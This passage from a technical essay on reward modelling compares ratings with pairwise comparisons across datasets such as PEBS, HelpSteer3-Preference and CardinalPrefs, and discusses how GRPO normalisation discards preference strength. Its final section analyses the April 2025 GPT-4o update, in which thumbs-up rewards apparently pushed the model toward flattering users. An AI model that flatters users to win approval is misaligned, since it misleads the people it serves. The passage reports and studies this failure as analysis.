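Losing the level cost the model nothing on RewardBench, which tests only the order of answers to the same prompt. *PEBS* gives an example of an improvement that such a test can't detect. It starts from a reward model trained on comparisons and fits a straight line for each of 1,394 PRISM users, to convert rewards into that user's scores from 0 to 100:

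score = αj × r(x, y) + βj

The offset βj reflects how lenient user j is, and the slope αj reflects how widely that user spreads scores. The method also pulls each user's line towards the average line, more strongly if the user gave few scores. Using a separate line for each user instead of one line for everybody reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Most of the reduction came from the offsets, so differences in leniency mattered more than differences in spread. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a user preferred stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers.

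A test made of comparisons can also favour models trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train chatbots either on their comparisons or on pairs made from their ratings, and versions of GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. In one test, MT-Bench, the judge scores answers from 1 to 10. In the other two, it compares each answer with one from an older model.

| Test | Before training | Trained on comparisons | Trained on pairs made from ratings |
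|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (average score) | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena-Hard (% wins) | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

The two chatbots were nearly equal when the judge scored answers individually, but the one trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when the judge compared answers. Results from Bansal and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment tended in the same direction. The comparison tests may simply be more sensitive, since MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and both chatbots' averages are near the top of its scale. But a developer who ran only Arena-Hard would have concluded that the ratings were poor training data, while MT-Bench alone would have shown almost no difference.

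### More comparisons, from more kinds of annotators

HelpSteer2-Preference's scores are now out of date. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that leading models had passed 95% on RewardBench and that some of its tasks contained clues to the right answer. In mathematics, for example, the result appeared in a box in right answers and after a heading in wrong ones. They instead used two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but these also measure whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

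The new dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons with strengths, and no separate scores. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Training on all of it gave a worse conventional reward model than training on either of two parts:

| Comparisons used | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
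| English: general, science and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Length explains part of this. The English model preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 85% of the time, but to a long wrong one only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the multilingual model. The two models seem to have learned different standards from their comparisons, so combining data can fail even when all of it has the same format. A reward model that writes a critique before giving its score did better with the combined data, scoring 75.1 on JudgeBench when trained on everything and 73.4 when trained on the English part.

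RM-Bench scores also didn't predict which reward model would train the better chatbot. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct won 87% of its Arena-Hard comparisons after training with the English reward model, and 70% after training with the multilingual one. The difference could reflect a real improvement, or an AI judge that favors longer answers, as the English reward model does.

### Why order alone can select the wrong model

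Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, so an improvement on one prompt can come with a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that plain comparisons can't show which of these trade-offs to accept. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, while model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6 units.

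An algorithm that uses only comparisons can provably select the wrong model. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a first prompt and another gives the better answer to a second. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. The problem disappears if a single model can give the best answer to every prompt, because both developers would then prefer that model.

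The Bradley–Terry model infers the distance between two answers from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an obvious difference therefore produces a large gap even if it matters little. The model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judging one pair, and makes no assumption about how gaps vary from pair to pair. Their other objection, that the strengths of preference labellers state don't follow the logistic curve, is therefore not sound.

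The argument also shows exactly what is missing. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same order only if

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x)

with a above zero. The constant b can differ for every prompt, which is the free constant that comparisons leave open anyway. But a must be the same everywhere. A developer who trains one model on many prompts therefore needs a common unit across them, though not a common zero.

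### Asking what an improvement is worth

To get such a unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much money they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 of these amounts from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount added 6% to 10% to the time per pair. The money was hypothetical, and for some pairs the labellers instead gave values relative to a reference improvement. Training fits the gap in rewards to the stated amount, w:

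loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

In one experiment, labellers compared two models' answers to three prompts, put a price on each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, a version of DPO that used the prices selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which uses only the order of the answers. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so order was usually enough. In those 48, the version that used prices was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times, with both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. This supports the argument for using prices, although labellers who had just priced three improvements may have compared the totals when they judged the models.

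In a simulation, training on the exact difference in reward between two options gave a 50% higher average reward than training only on which option had the higher reward. The simulation did not test whether people can judge the strength of their preferences that precisely.

The results from training a chatbot on the real amounts are much weaker. On held-out pairs, both methods picked the preferred answer only about half the time, 51.1% for ordinary DPO and 51.6% with the amounts. With each pair weighted by its amount, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. The chatbots won 3.8% and 5.9% of their Arena-Hard comparisons, or about 19 and 30 of 500, a difference that could be chance. The held-out results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Under a weaker penalty, training on the amounts reached 65.0%, while under a stronger one both methods fell to 34.0%,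 well below chance. With swings that large, one can't attribute a gain of a few points to the labels.

### Whether one person's strengths match another's

Economists have long doubted that strength of preference can be compared between people. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by treating the preference as the developer's own, so nobody has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. But the amounts come from five labellers, and each training pair has an amount from only one of them. The researchers therefore divide each amount by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts.

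Suppose one labeller offers $10 to remove a medical error and another offers $20 for a clearer layout. In dollars, the layout counts for more. If the standard deviations of their offers are $5 and $20, dividing each offer by its labeller's standard deviation gives strengths of 2 and 1, so the error counts for more. As with ratings, this correction is right only if both labellers saw equally important pairs. In a small check, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, but it is unclear from the paper whether they agreed on choices or on amounts.

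Steps labelled in words have the same problem. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators of the general, science and code prompts most often called one answer "better", while the averaged preferences on the multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the company whose annotators gave the stronger preferences also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered around zero, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, a loss that multiplies by preference strength gives more influence to groups that readily say "much better".

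A developer could also set the weights directly, for example by counting each medical prompt as much as ten casual ones. This is cruder than weighting each pair separately, but it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences.

### What each use of a reward model requires

| Use | What the rewards must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to a prompt | Order within the prompt |
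| Training one model on many prompts | Also the relative size of gaps in different prompts |
| Filtering data, refusing to show bad answers, reporting quality | Also a common level across prompts |

Comparisons are enough for the first use. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists if people only compare answers. It proposes judging a reward model by how well the model reproduces the win rates between answers, a measure that doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

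For the second use, a developer also has to check that the training method keeps the information about how strong preferences are. A popular method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, rewards of 0 and 100 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 0.2. A developer who paid for careful measures of strength could therefore lose them at this step. The method that Wang and colleagues used for their best chatbot subtracts an average but doesn't divide, so it keeps the size of the gaps between rewards.

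Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, chose ratings over comparisons for training an image generator. They trained one reward model on scores from 1 to 5 and another on comparisons, and found that the rating-based model led to better textures and fewer flaws, which they attribute to the richer information in absolute scores. But their training builds on GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so any advantage must come from how the reward model ranked images of the same prompt and how far apart it scored them. The instructions also differed. Annotators who compared images had to prioritise faithfulness to the prompt and then structural distortions, while those who rated images scored only quality and fidelity, meaning physical correctness and the absence of AI artefacts. The report supports the choice with sample images and no measurements,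 so it is limited evidence that ratings work better.

The third use needs ratings or some other anchor. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data, because a developer can keep every answer that scores at least 3. With a reward model trained on comparisons, the developer can keep the best of ten answers to each prompt, but for some prompts all ten will be bad. Even with ratings, the level of the scores depends on who gave them, as the large offsets in *PEBS* show.

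### Rater and format terms in one reward model

A single reward model could learn from both ratings and comparisons if it gave each rater separate rating thresholds and each format its own level of consistency. Researchers have built parts of such a model. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted a separate consistency coefficient to each type of feedback, which produced better rewards than using a default coefficient. Overestimating people's consistency made the learned rewards much worse. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns the rewards together with each worker's reliability, but only from comparisons.

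Such terms make fitting harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when the reward and people's consistency are both unknown, the loss may not be convex, so a search can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Fageot and colleagues avoid this problem in SCoRa, but they do so by giving all raters the same threshold.

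*PEBS* keeps training simple by fitting a line for each user after the reward model is finished. It needs at least five scores from a user to do better than a single line for all users, and with about three it does worse. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist scored five research hypotheses. To avoid the effect of raters' scoring habits, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons between hypotheses judged by the same scientist. This discards all ties and any information about how high or low the scores were.

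A reward model can also behave differently when it scores than when it compares. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a model that can either score a robot's attempt at a task or compare two attempts. Its judgments correlated with human ratings at 0.42 when it scored and 0.55 when it compared, and the other models tested also had higher correlations when comparing. A developer who trains on both kinds of human data therefore still has to choose whether the model should output scores or comparisons.

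### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer adds ratings as a separate reward instead of pooling them with other judgments. Pooling treats a thumbs-up for a flattering answer as evidence of the answer's quality, which other judgments can outweigh. When thumbs are a separate reward, training can lower quality to get more thumbs-ups. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 and raises its thumbs reward by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05, so training discourages it. At a weight of 0.7, flattery raises the total by 0.05, so training encourages it.

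OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The update also made more use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI blames the combination and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It doesn't say that the thumbs data alone caused the flattery, or that a comparison format would have prevented it.

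OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that pleases someone in the moment may serve them badly over a month, and neither a thumbs-up nor a side-by-side choice made on the spot would record that harm. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

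The tests before release couldn't settle the matter, because they relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions.
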